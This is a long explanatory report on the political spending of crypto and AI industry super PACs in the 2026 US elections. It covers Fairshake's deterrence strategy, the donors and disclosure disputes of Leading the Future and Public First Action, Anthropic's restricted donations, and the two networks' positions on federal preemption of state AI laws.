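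| Attacks it can afford | Lawmakers who speak up | Chance of attack for each | Expected loss for each | Worth speaking up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 10% | 2 points | No |
| 2 | 60 | 3.3% | 0.67 points | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 4 points | No |

A super PAC that can afford six attacks can silence all 60 lawmakers, possibly without attacking anyone. Two attacks would cost about $20 million, based on the campaign against Porter. If the super PAC can afford only two, all 60 lawmakers would be safe speaking up together. But each is safe only if at least 40 speak, so a lawmaker who doubts that enough others will join in has reason to stay quiet.

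Announcing the money early makes the threat credible before any lawmaker votes. In January 2026, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million, the same week a Senate committee voted on a crypto bill, as Fortune (2026) reported. Keeping the targets secret also helps, because everyone remains a possible target. In May, Fairshake still had $165 million and had not named its races, which angered Republicans who wanted its help, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

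The calculation depends on how much lawmakers think an attack would hurt them. If the 60 thought it would lose them 5 points instead of 20, the expected loss in the first row would be half a point and all of them would speak up. Fairshake therefore had good reason to claim credit for defeats that had several causes. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). A crypto advocate told Mueller that Fairshake chose its races to try to build up a "mystique."

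Targeting Porter could have weakened the threat in one respect. She had said little about crypto, and silence protects lawmakers only if it makes them less likely to be targets. Other politicians might have concluded that they needed to support the industry openly. Duhigg reports that after her defeat, candidates in New York, Arizona, Maryland and Michigan began to make statements in favor of crypto. They may have wanted the industry's money as well as feared it, since Fairshake also increases what candidates gain by taking the industry's side.

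### Advertisements about other issues

Fairshake's ads typically do not mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Campaigns usually advertise on the issues they think will persuade people, so this suggests Fairshake did not expect crypto to change many votes.

This makes the super PAC's influence different from the kind Hill describes, which comes from the minority's own votes. A Californian who turned against Porter because an ad called her a hypocrite may have had no opinion on crypto. Yet other lawmakers could see her defeat and become friendlier to the industry. By appealing to voters' other concerns, the donors could have a large effect on lawmakers even if few voters cared about crypto.

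The industry does have some committed supporters. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, mobilized people to send 60,000 emails to congressional offices before a Senate vote in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto builds 2026 war chest to protect foothold in Congress*. Lawmakers can learn something from those emails about how much the senders care about crypto, but they can't learn from Porter's defeat how much voters care about it.

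### What Congress did next

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money. Loeb & Loeb's *Reflections on "Crypto Week" and What Comes Next* calls it the first federal law on any type of digital asset. An earlier version had failed in the Senate for lack of Democratic support, but the bill later passed a test vote there with the help of 16 Democrats, including Schiff. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it, and 78 voted for the Clarity Act, a broader bill on regulating digital assets.

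Fear of Fairshake is one of several possible explanations. In 2024 President Biden and his regulators were skeptical of crypto, and most House Democrats followed their lead and voted against bills that favored it. By 2025 Democrats had no president of their own to follow, and Trump strongly supported the industry. The GENIUS Act also appeared to prohibit interest payments on stablecoins, which helped persuade banks not to fight it hard.

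The industry also had influence through lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Crypto industry spent tens of millions influencing now-delayed cryptocurrency regulations* reports that in January 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee postponed work on the Clarity Act hours after Coinbase's chief executive came out against the text.

Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, tried to separate some of these causes. They analyzed the votes of 212 House Democrats on the two bills and added up the crypto money behind each lawmaker since the 2022 election cycle. The totals include super PAC spending for the lawmaker, minus spending against them. They then tested whether the money predicted votes after controlling for ideology, the share of district households with incomes above $200,000 and the Hispanic share of the district's population.

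House Democrats who had received more crypto industry money were more likely to vote for the GENIUS Act. Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). At that rate, an additional $100,000 would correspond to an increase from a 50% chance of a yes vote to about 55%. About four in five House Democrats had received less than $100,000. The association for the Clarity Act was half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

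The study compares Democrats with one another in a single year, so party and a change of president can't easily explain the differences it found, though they could still explain why Democrats as a group moved. It is also unclear whether the money changed lawmakers' positions, because the industry may have given to lawmakers who already agreed with it and the analysis did not measure lobbying.

The method is poorly suited to detecting deterrence, because a lawmaker who voted yes out of fear, without receiving any money, would make the link between money and votes look weaker. Ferguson and colleagues found that lawmakers' margins of victory made no difference, even though those with narrow margins might be the most afraid. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because Fairshake attacked Porter and Bowman in primaries, and a Democrat who is safe in November can still be vulnerable in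 a primary.

The industry's success in Congress then stalled. A Senate committee advanced the Clarity Act without bipartisan support in the week of Fairshake's $193 million announcement. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the full Senate blocked the bill in September 2026.

### The 2026 elections

Fairshake's network spent $154.5 million in the 2026 elections and said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates were almost certain to win many of those races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counts these separately and finds that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to the losing side.

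Its most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Brown ran for the state's other Senate seat. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million against him and for his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, compared with about $40 million in 2024. This time Brown won, as Democrats did well across the country. His win shows that a critic of the industry can overcome even more spending than in the race that supposedly ended his career. Comparing the two elections doesn't isolate the effect of the money, however, because the opponent and the national mood had both changed.

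White argues that the losses greatly reduce Fairshake's leverage, because much of it came from lawmakers' fear. The losses do give lawmakers good reason to expect less damage from an attack. But Fairshake could still attack them. It has $67.4 million left, enough for six more campaigns the size of the one against Porter, and even a candidate who expects to survive an attack may prefer to avoid it.

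## Who funds Leading the Future and its allies, and what do they want?

AI investors and executives announced Leading the Future, their own version of Fairshake, on August 25, 2025. In the launch release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promises to "elect pro-innovation candidates at scale" in both parties. Its named supporters include Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, an AI search company.

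Two political strategists run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm whose clients include much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the AI network as explicitly modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and notes that Vlasto is a strategist for both.

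Moffatt and Vlasto present the network as the industry's attempt to catch up with advocates of regulation who had already organized. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that at the launch they called it "the counterforce" to those who would "erect a patchwork of regulation." Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that in October 2025 they promised to challenge misinformation from "ideological groups."

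States had already begun to regulate AI before the network existed, but the industry's preferred policy had also just failed in Congress. Earlier that summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a limit on state AI laws from a larger bill. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) describes the election spending as the industry's next move after that defeat.

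### One fund and several outlets

Leading the Future is both the name of the network and the name of its main super PAC. The main super PAC collects large gifts and passes money to affiliates, which pay for the campaigning. Citation Needed's tracker shows how they divided $37.3 million of spending across 50 federal races:

| Group | What it does | Reported spending on races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Collects money and funds the others | None directly |
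| Think Big | Campaigns in Democratic contests | $18.5 million |
| American Mission | Campaigns in Republican contests | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favor data centers | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | Runs issue ads as a nonprofit | Not in the tracker |

The main super PAC gave $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. It also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state politics, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Building the Future began running ads only in mid-October 2026.

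The network spent half of the $37.3 million supporting Republicans and 28% supporting Democrats. It spent the remaining 22%, or $8.2 million, opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. It reported no spending against Republicans. Like Fairshake, it spent most of its money supporting allies and a smaller share attacking one prominent critic.

### Four people gave nearly all of the reported money

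Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, lists few gifts. A16Z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company, gave $25 million on August 22. The filing attributes this equally to Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, and Perplexity gave $100,000. The only other income was $210,579 in bank interest.

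Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, bringing their totals to $25 million each. The Brockmans' combined total remained $25 million. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, an online publication about AI politics, lists the same four people as the source of $75 million by the end of March.

Two of the affiliates also received smaller gifts directly. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company of Lonsdale's gave $250,000 to American Mission. If we add these to Perplexity's gift, the network's super PACs reported $75.85 million from outside donors, and the share from the four largest was

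$75 million ÷ $75.85 million = 98.9%.

About two thirds of the total came from the founders of one venture capital firm and another third from one married couple. The launch release says the network will serve as the "political and policy center of gravity" for the AI industry. It also mentions the millions of developers who build AI tools, who may share the network's views but did not pay for its super PACs.

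These records don't list OpenAI as a donor, although news reports often link the network to the company because Brockman is OpenAI's president. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so the records can't show whether OpenAI or any other company gave to it.

### Why published totals range from $50 million to $140 million

News reports have given very different figures for how much the network raised. Most of the figures are accurate, but they measure different things as of different dates.

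| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Money that supporters had committed at the launch in August 2025 |
| $50.3 million | What the main super PAC reported receiving in 2025 |
| $125 million | What the network said it and all its affiliates raised in 2025 |
| $75.1 million | Gifts to the main super PAC over the whole election cycle |
| $80.8 million | The sum of what three of the super PACs received |
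| More than $140 million | What the network said in April 2026 that it and all its affiliates had raised |

The $80.8 million seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the main super PAC and again when that PAC gave it to Think Big. Some reports also confuse the network's announcements with its filings. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes the $125 million to FEC records, which show about $75 million.

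The network's own total for 2025 was roughly $74 million higher than the total in its super PACs' filings, and its cash helps explain the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the network said it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, while its super PACs' filings showed $49.6 million. The other $20 million or so was therefore held somewhere that federal election filings do not cover, such as the nonprofit or state committees.

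Some of the rest may have been pledged but not yet paid. If the network had received all $125 million and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in its first four and a half months. Its federal super PACs spent only about $1.5 million of that. Build American AI was planning an eight-figure advertising campaign, which could cost from $10 million to $99 million, but the campaign was due to run into the spring, so some of that spending may have come later.

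The main super PAC received $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, yet the network's next announcement raised its stated total only from $125 million to "more than $140 million." The simplest explanation is that the $125 million already included part of the February gift. The $75.1 million is the safest figure for comparisons with other super PACs, because donors had paid it and the committee reported it under penalty of law. It is a minimum for the whole network, because it excludes whatever the nonprofit raised.

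### The case for a single national rulebook

In its launch release, Leading the Future says it will oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or make AI's benefits harder to deliver. It also objects to "unduly constraining or delaying AI development." Almost nobody favors undue constraint, so the network's position depends on which constraints it considers undue. Its most specific demand is for one set of federal rules instead of separate state rules.

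There is a reasonable argument for this. Developers generally offer the same model nationwide, and states introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025. Suppose that complying with one state's reporting law costs any company $300,000 a year in legal and engineering work. Ten different state laws would then cost it $3 million a year. A company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue might have to close or avoid some states. Ten identical laws would cost little more than one, so the extra cost comes from differences between the laws, which a single federal law would remove.

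The argument also has a democratic side. If companies can't practically build a separate model for each state, the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. A Texan cannot vote for California's legislators. Congress answers to voters in every state, so it arguably has a better claim to decide how companies should build a product that the whole country uses.

Both points are weaker for the laws that the two AI networks mainly fight over. Developers covered by frontier safety laws can generally afford lawyers. Most of the thousand bills never became law, and New York's changes to its RAISE Act before enactment brought it closer to California's law. The democratic point is a reason for Congress to write rules, but a weaker reason to block state laws while Congress has written none.

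The network's other main arguments are about jobs and China. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said at the launch that AI could drive growth and create jobs across the economy. McCune also called AI "a race with China" and warned that without the right policies the United States could lose its lead, and with it economic strength and national security (CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*).

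If AI is as important as McCune thinks, falling behind an authoritarian rival would be a serious loss, and people who care mostly about safety have reason to worry about it too. But the argument holds only if state laws would slow American developers enough to affect the race, and the launch release doesn't estimate the delay. A strict licensing system might cause a long delay, while a duty to publish safety information and report incidents would probably cause a much shorter one.

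### Which safeguards the network accepts

Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes all state laws and cites its support for the RAISE Act as evidence. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains how the network could support the law yet spend about $8 million against Bores, who wrote it. Bores had pushed for a stricter version. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, and the network supports the weakened version.

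CNBC also finds that both AI networks favor some protections for children online. In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said they would support candidates committed to a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities." In May Leading the Future endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said AI needs regulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists their reasons as privacy, security, jobs and the environment.

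The network therefore does not oppose every binding rule, since it accepts at least some mandatory reporting by frontier developers. Critics who call "national framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws still have a point, because the network has been much clearer about wanting uniform rules than about what those rules should contain. Vlasto told CNBC that the framework should be "broad, national, consistent," which leaves open what developers would have to do. If the network backed a federal bill that copied the RAISE Act's final requirements, the charge of euphemism would be mostly wrong.

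Data centers are the issue on which the network most plausibly opposes a majority of the public, because public opinion on them is clearer. Most Americans in the Gallup poll opposed data centers in their own area, and Building the Future exists to help candidates who favor them. But a person can oppose a data center nearby and accept data centers elsewhere, so the poll does not show that most of the public rejects the committee's whole position.

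### What the advertisements talk about

Ben McAdams, a Democrat, and Chris Gober, a Republican, both ran for the House in 2026 with the network's help. An online ad in Utah said voters could trust McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," President Trump's political movement. An ad in Texas called Gober a "MAGA warrior." Think Big paid for the first ad and American Mission for the second, so the same few donors ultimately funded both.

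Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the two AI networks and found that the ads often do not mention AI, citing examples from both. The safety network's super PACs also ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, was seeking an open seat in a crowded Republican primary. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission had spent about $747,000 on the race by late February, including about $372,000 to air the "MAGA warrior" ad. It accounted for nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf. The closest the ad came to mentioning AI was a claim that Gober supported investment in Texas technology to "defeat China."

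In another Texas primary, American Mission spent about $511,000 on ads for Jessica Steinmann. One ad said she would "promote and advance American innovation," support the police, and make life more affordable.

The Texas Tribune connects the silence about AI to polls in which most voters are skeptical of the technology. An ad that praised a candidate for favoring light regulation might well lose votes. The candidates did state their views on their campaign websites. Gober's promised to champion "smart investments in American AI infrastructure," and Steinmann's had a section on cutting regulations to stay ahead of China. But most of the people the ads reached would have had little reason to check.

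Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI super PACs were choosing candidates who already agreed with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." This may be less corrupt than buying a politician's vote, since nobody has to change position in return for help, but it can still change policy if the favored candidates would otherwise have lost.

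Build American AI promotes the industry's legislative agenda, so it does talk about AI. Its methods have also drawn criticism. According to doc.surf's *Leading the Future*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Wired reported in May 2026 that the nonprofit's campaign offered TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 per video to warn about Chinese AI from a script. The aim, as reportedly described in internal documents, was to "subtly shift public debate." Viewers would have had trouble recognizing such a video as part of an industry campaign about regulation.

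### Payments to two new companies in Delaware

Another dispute is over where the super PACs' money went. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* names the two Delaware companies at the center of the group's May 2026 FEC complaint. Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants over $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its disbursements, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group over $4.1 million, or 94.4%.

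By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

The complaint depends on whether the two companies are genuine vendors. Each supposedly supplied a wide range of campaign services within weeks of forming. The Campaign Legal Center considers this implausible and believes established firms did the work as subcontractors. It argues that if the companies exist only on paper, federal law requires the super PACs to name the firms behind them. The evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, since a new company can hire experienced people and no public record yet shows who made the ads.

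The Campaign Legal Center offers two possible motives. Vendors might not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation. Political firms also tend to serve only one party, so a firm that worked for a network active in both parties could face pressure from its usual clients. Neither motive would excuse a false report. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

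The super PACs disclosed their donors, which matters more than disclosing vendors for judging whether a small group has too much influence. Anyone could trace the money behind the Gober ad through public filings. American Mission got most of its money from Leading the Future, whose filings list Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans as donors. A search for who made the ad would probably lead only to Summit Ridge and its mail center. Build American AI leaves a larger gap in donor disclosure, and that gap is entirely legal.

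### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Other groups with similar aims also spent money in 2026. Meta concentrated on state politics. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including legislative seats and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

State elections are a natural priority for Meta because it owns data center campuses in Texas. State and local officials there have clashed over whether to regulate data centers, which use a great deal of water and power, and the legislature is due to take up the issue in 2027. Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to limit what states can do, but a federal law on AI models would not necessarily settle disputes over data centers.

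AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million by August 2026, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The spending figure covers only federal races, so it leaves out state spending.

Innovation Council Action works at the national level and is closer to the president. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, backs it. The group pledged about $100 million and planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, then use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The Next Web reports that the group's donors include the Winklevoss twins, who made their fortune in crypto, and people connected to Musk's company xAI.

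Both groups want a national standard that overrides many state laws. Trump's framework urges Congress to override those that "impose undue burdens," language very close to Leading the Future's. But Innovation Council Action's scorecard is based on Trump's agenda, so it will tend to favor Republicans, whereas Leading the Future also wants Democratic allies. A Democrat who supported federal preemption in exchange for strong child safety rules might be acceptable to Leading the Future but score badly with Innovation Council Action.

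Innovation Council Action's $100 million is also harder to verify than Leading the Future's money because the group is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, like Build American AI, and doesn't file super PAC reports. Like the $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch, the pledge is an amount the group intended to spend, so adding it to money that donors have already paid would overstate the industry's resources.

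## Who funds the super PACs that favor AI safety rules?

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). They set it up to oppose Leading the Future, which had started about three months earlier. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First, works with both parties and passes most of its money to the other two.

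Each network presents itself as a response to the other side. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the sequence began with Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might never have formed without that support.

Public First Action's main promise to politicians is protection. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson as saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." The promise aims to counter spending that deters lawmakers from speaking up. In the earlier example, 60 lawmakers stayed quiet because each faced a 10% chance of losing 20 percentage points. If friendly ads cut the damage from an attack to less than 10 points, the expected loss would fall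 below the 1-point gain from speaking up. The ads would only have to undo a little over half of the damage, but lawmakers would have to believe in advance that the help would come.

Before the general election, Citation Needed's tracker page *Public First* counted $23.3 million of spending by the network across 14 races. About two thirds supported Democrats, 28% supported Republicans, and the rest opposed Republicans. More than half of the total, $13.2 million, supported one candidate, Alex Bores in New York.

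### Where the super PACs got their money

Most of the money came through the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Koltai found in FEC filings that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First, or $24.3 million in all. Citation Needed lists about $4.3 million in gifts from everyone else. The nonprofit's share was therefore about

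$24.3 million ÷ $28.6 million = 85%.

Anthropic employees gave most of the remaining 15%. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May 2026, and five colleagues gave another $2.15 million. The largest of those five gifts was $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a researcher. Employees of competing companies also gave, including one at Google DeepMind ($250,000) and one at OpenAI ($5,000).

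The largest named donor from outside the industry is Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. In Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Cohen said he meant the gift to counteract the AI industry's political spending, particularly Leading the Future's. Public First Action's organizers say the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which included the New York primary, because people were angry about the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. The public can't check this explanation without knowing who gave the money.

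The industry network discloses more about its election money, because the safety network's super PACs mostly name their own nonprofit as the donor. Transformer notes that this fits poorly with Public First Action's policy agenda, which puts accountability and transparency first. Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard," and both parties use it. But it prevents voters from learning whether the safety network depends on a few people, as the industry network does.

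Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Amodei both gave as individuals, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears as a donor to a super PAC. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, about eight times the combined total from all Anthropic employees in the records.

### Anthropic's $40 million and the rule against using it for elections

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026. Many news outlets, including Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), reported the gift as campaign money. Two months later, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction before, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

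Anthropic disclosed the restriction after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits federal contractors from making political contributions. The company may therefore have imposed it for legal reasons as well as to stay out of campaigns. The law also affects donors to the other side. Transformer describes Perplexity as a government contractor whose $100,000 gift to Leading the Future came through a technically separate company, Perplex AI.

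In July Anthropic gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The money was only for public education and policy work.

Education of this kind can come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The ads may count as education under tax law because they did not tell anyone how to vote, but they may also have helped him with voters. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for them.

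### How restricted money can free other money

Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million that it may spend on anything, and it plans to spend $12 million on education and $8 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can now pay for its planned education work from the gift and move the $12 million to elections. Its election spending would rise from $8 million to $20 million, although none of the company's money would go to elections.

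The most that a restricted gift can free is whichever is smaller:

- the gift itself, or
- what the group would otherwise have spent on the same purpose from its own unrestricted money.

A nonprofit that had planned no education work would have nothing to move, and the gift would free nothing.

Under tax law, spending on education also raises the amount a 501(c)(4) can spend on elections. Election work may not be the group's primary activity, which in practice usually means keeping it below half of total spending, so each extra dollar spent on education raises the limit by 50 cents. A group that spends $60 million in total can put just under $30 million into elections. If it spends another $40 million on education, the limit rises to just under $50 million.

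There is some evidence that Anthropic's first gift had an effect of this kind. Before the gift, the nonprofit had sent its super PACs only $50,000. Between February 17 and 24, starting five days after the gift was announced, it sent them $5.5 million. But Texas and North Carolina were about to hold primaries in which the network supported candidates, so the nonprofit might have sent the money that week anyway.

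The group's own fundraising totals suggest that Anthropic's restricted gift did little to free up other money for elections. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic had given $20 million of that. The other $60 million or so would have covered all $24.3 million of its payments to super PACs, with more than half left over. Even without Anthropic's money, the group could have made those payments within the limit on political activity, as long as it spent at least $49 million of the other donors' money in total.

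These totals come from the group itself, though, and may include pledges. Other donors may also have restricted their gifts. Settling the question would require knowing what Public First Action would have spent on education without Anthropic's money, and the group has published no such budget.

Transformer argues that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, which could have attracted other donors and reassured politicians. No restriction on the gift could prevent such a benefit. For two months, candidates and donors had reason to believe that a very rich company was paying for the network's campaigns.

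Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic." By the group's own figures, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of its money by the end of June, and at most about 40% after the July gift. If the nonprofit honored the restriction, Anthropic supplied none of the super PACs' money. The company is still by far the largest publicly named donor.

### Which side spent more

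By late June 2026, safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on races and industry groups $22 million, according to Transformer's count, which Rogelberg reports. The safety groups' lead came entirely from New York, where they spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Elsewhere, industry groups had spent about $14 million and safety groups less than $9 million.

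The $28 million also includes groups outside the Public First network. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds one of them, the super PAC You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million on Bores, according to NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that the industry was already ahead by early July when only the two main networks are compared.

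| When | Safety side | Industry side | What the safety figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | Nearly $28 million | $22 million | All safety groups |
| Early July | $20.8 million | $24.7 million | Public First network |
| End of the cycle | At least $23.9 million | $37.3 million | Public First network |
| End of the cycle | About $31 million to $42 million | $37.3 million | All safety groups |

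The $23.9 million is the sum of Citation Needed's pre-election count and the $600,000 that White reports the network spent against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado. It is a minimum because the network may have made other late purchases.

The range in the last row is an estimate. The lower end is the June figure plus known later spending, including $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on House and Senate races. Subtracting the industry network's $37.3 million gives the upper end, $41.7 million for all other AI super PACs.

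Not all of that belongs to the safety side. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million, some of it on an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The safety side as a whole may therefore have finished slightly ahead of the industry network or several million dollars behind it, but it no longer had the clear lead it held in June.

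Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The safety side has no comparable figure because its super PACs hold little cash at any one time and its nonprofit doesn't publish a balance. Its three super PACs had about $2 million between them at the end of June, according to the filings in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), although their parent had announced $80 million.

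### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it supports?

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it argued that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and that powerful systems might act outside their users' control. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to organizations that oppose safeguards. By July it also wanted to draw more attention to the debate.

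Critics suspect a commercial motive. White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the companies with a financial interest in how government regulates AI.

A company can benefit from regulation of its own industry in several ways. One is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, as in the earlier example of state reporting laws. Anthropic replies that the transparency rules it wants should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they would not hold back smaller companies. This is a good answer for most start-ups, but a weaker one for a young company that is trying to build a frontier model and would come under the rules just as it began to compete with Anthropic. It has little bearing on OpenAI or Google, which can easily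 afford to comply.

A company can also benefit from a law that requires what it already does. Suppose Anthropic spends heavily on safety testing and a competitor doesn't. A law that requires the testing would cost Anthropic almost nothing and take away the competitor's advantage. But a company that sincerely worried about safety would want the same law, because otherwise it would spend money on safety that its competitors did not. Anthropic's support for such a law is therefore poor evidence of either motive.

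Support for rules that could cost Anthropic a great deal would be better evidence. In its July announcement, Anthropic called for governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block the most capable models would threaten the companies that make them, including Anthropic. This fits its claim that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." But the cost is still hypothetical, and a company can call for a strict law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass.

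Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on AI chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. It defends both policies on national security grounds, which may be sound, but they would also serve its commercial interests by handicapping its Chinese competitors.

The mix of donors counts against a purely commercial explanation for the network's funding. Carson told CNBC that donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, who have no obvious financial reason to help Anthropic. But their known gifts are small next to those of Anthropic's staff, who may gain from the company's success. Most of the nonprofit's donors are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

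### Where the two networks' policies overlap

| Issue | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Wants strong national safeguards | Wants one broad national framework |
| State laws | Opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Wants national rules instead of separate state ones |
| New York's RAISE Act | Backed Bores, who sought a stricter version | Supports the final, weaker version |
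| Children online | Favors protections | Favors protections |
| Competition with China | Wants export controls on AI chips | Opposes rules that it thinks would slow US developers |

The networks' positions on preemption are closer than their ads and press releases suggest. Carson told CNBC that if Congress adopts a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." Leading the Future already accepts some mandatory reporting.

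Leading the Future and Public First Action differ more on what a national law should contain. Public First Action wants frontier developers to be transparent, and also wants targeted rules on the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's July proposals go further by letting the government block a model, not just require a report about it. If a federal bill copied the RAISE Act's final reporting requirements and overrode all other state laws on frontier AI, Leading the Future could support it without changing its position. Public First Action would have to decide whether reporting requirements alone were worth giving up the states' power to demand more.

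## What did the spending achieve in the 2026 elections?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $50.2 million of this as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. The Democratic lead comes from a single Democratic House primary in New York, which took about $27 million, or a third of the total. Because all the candidates were Democrats, spending for or against any of them counts as helping a Democrat. Without that race, Republicans would be ahead by about $29 million to $23 million.

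The two main networks spent at least $61 million, of which $50.7 million, or roughly 83%, went to primaries. Many congressional districts lean so heavily toward one party that its primary effectively decides who goes to Congress.

### The first primaries

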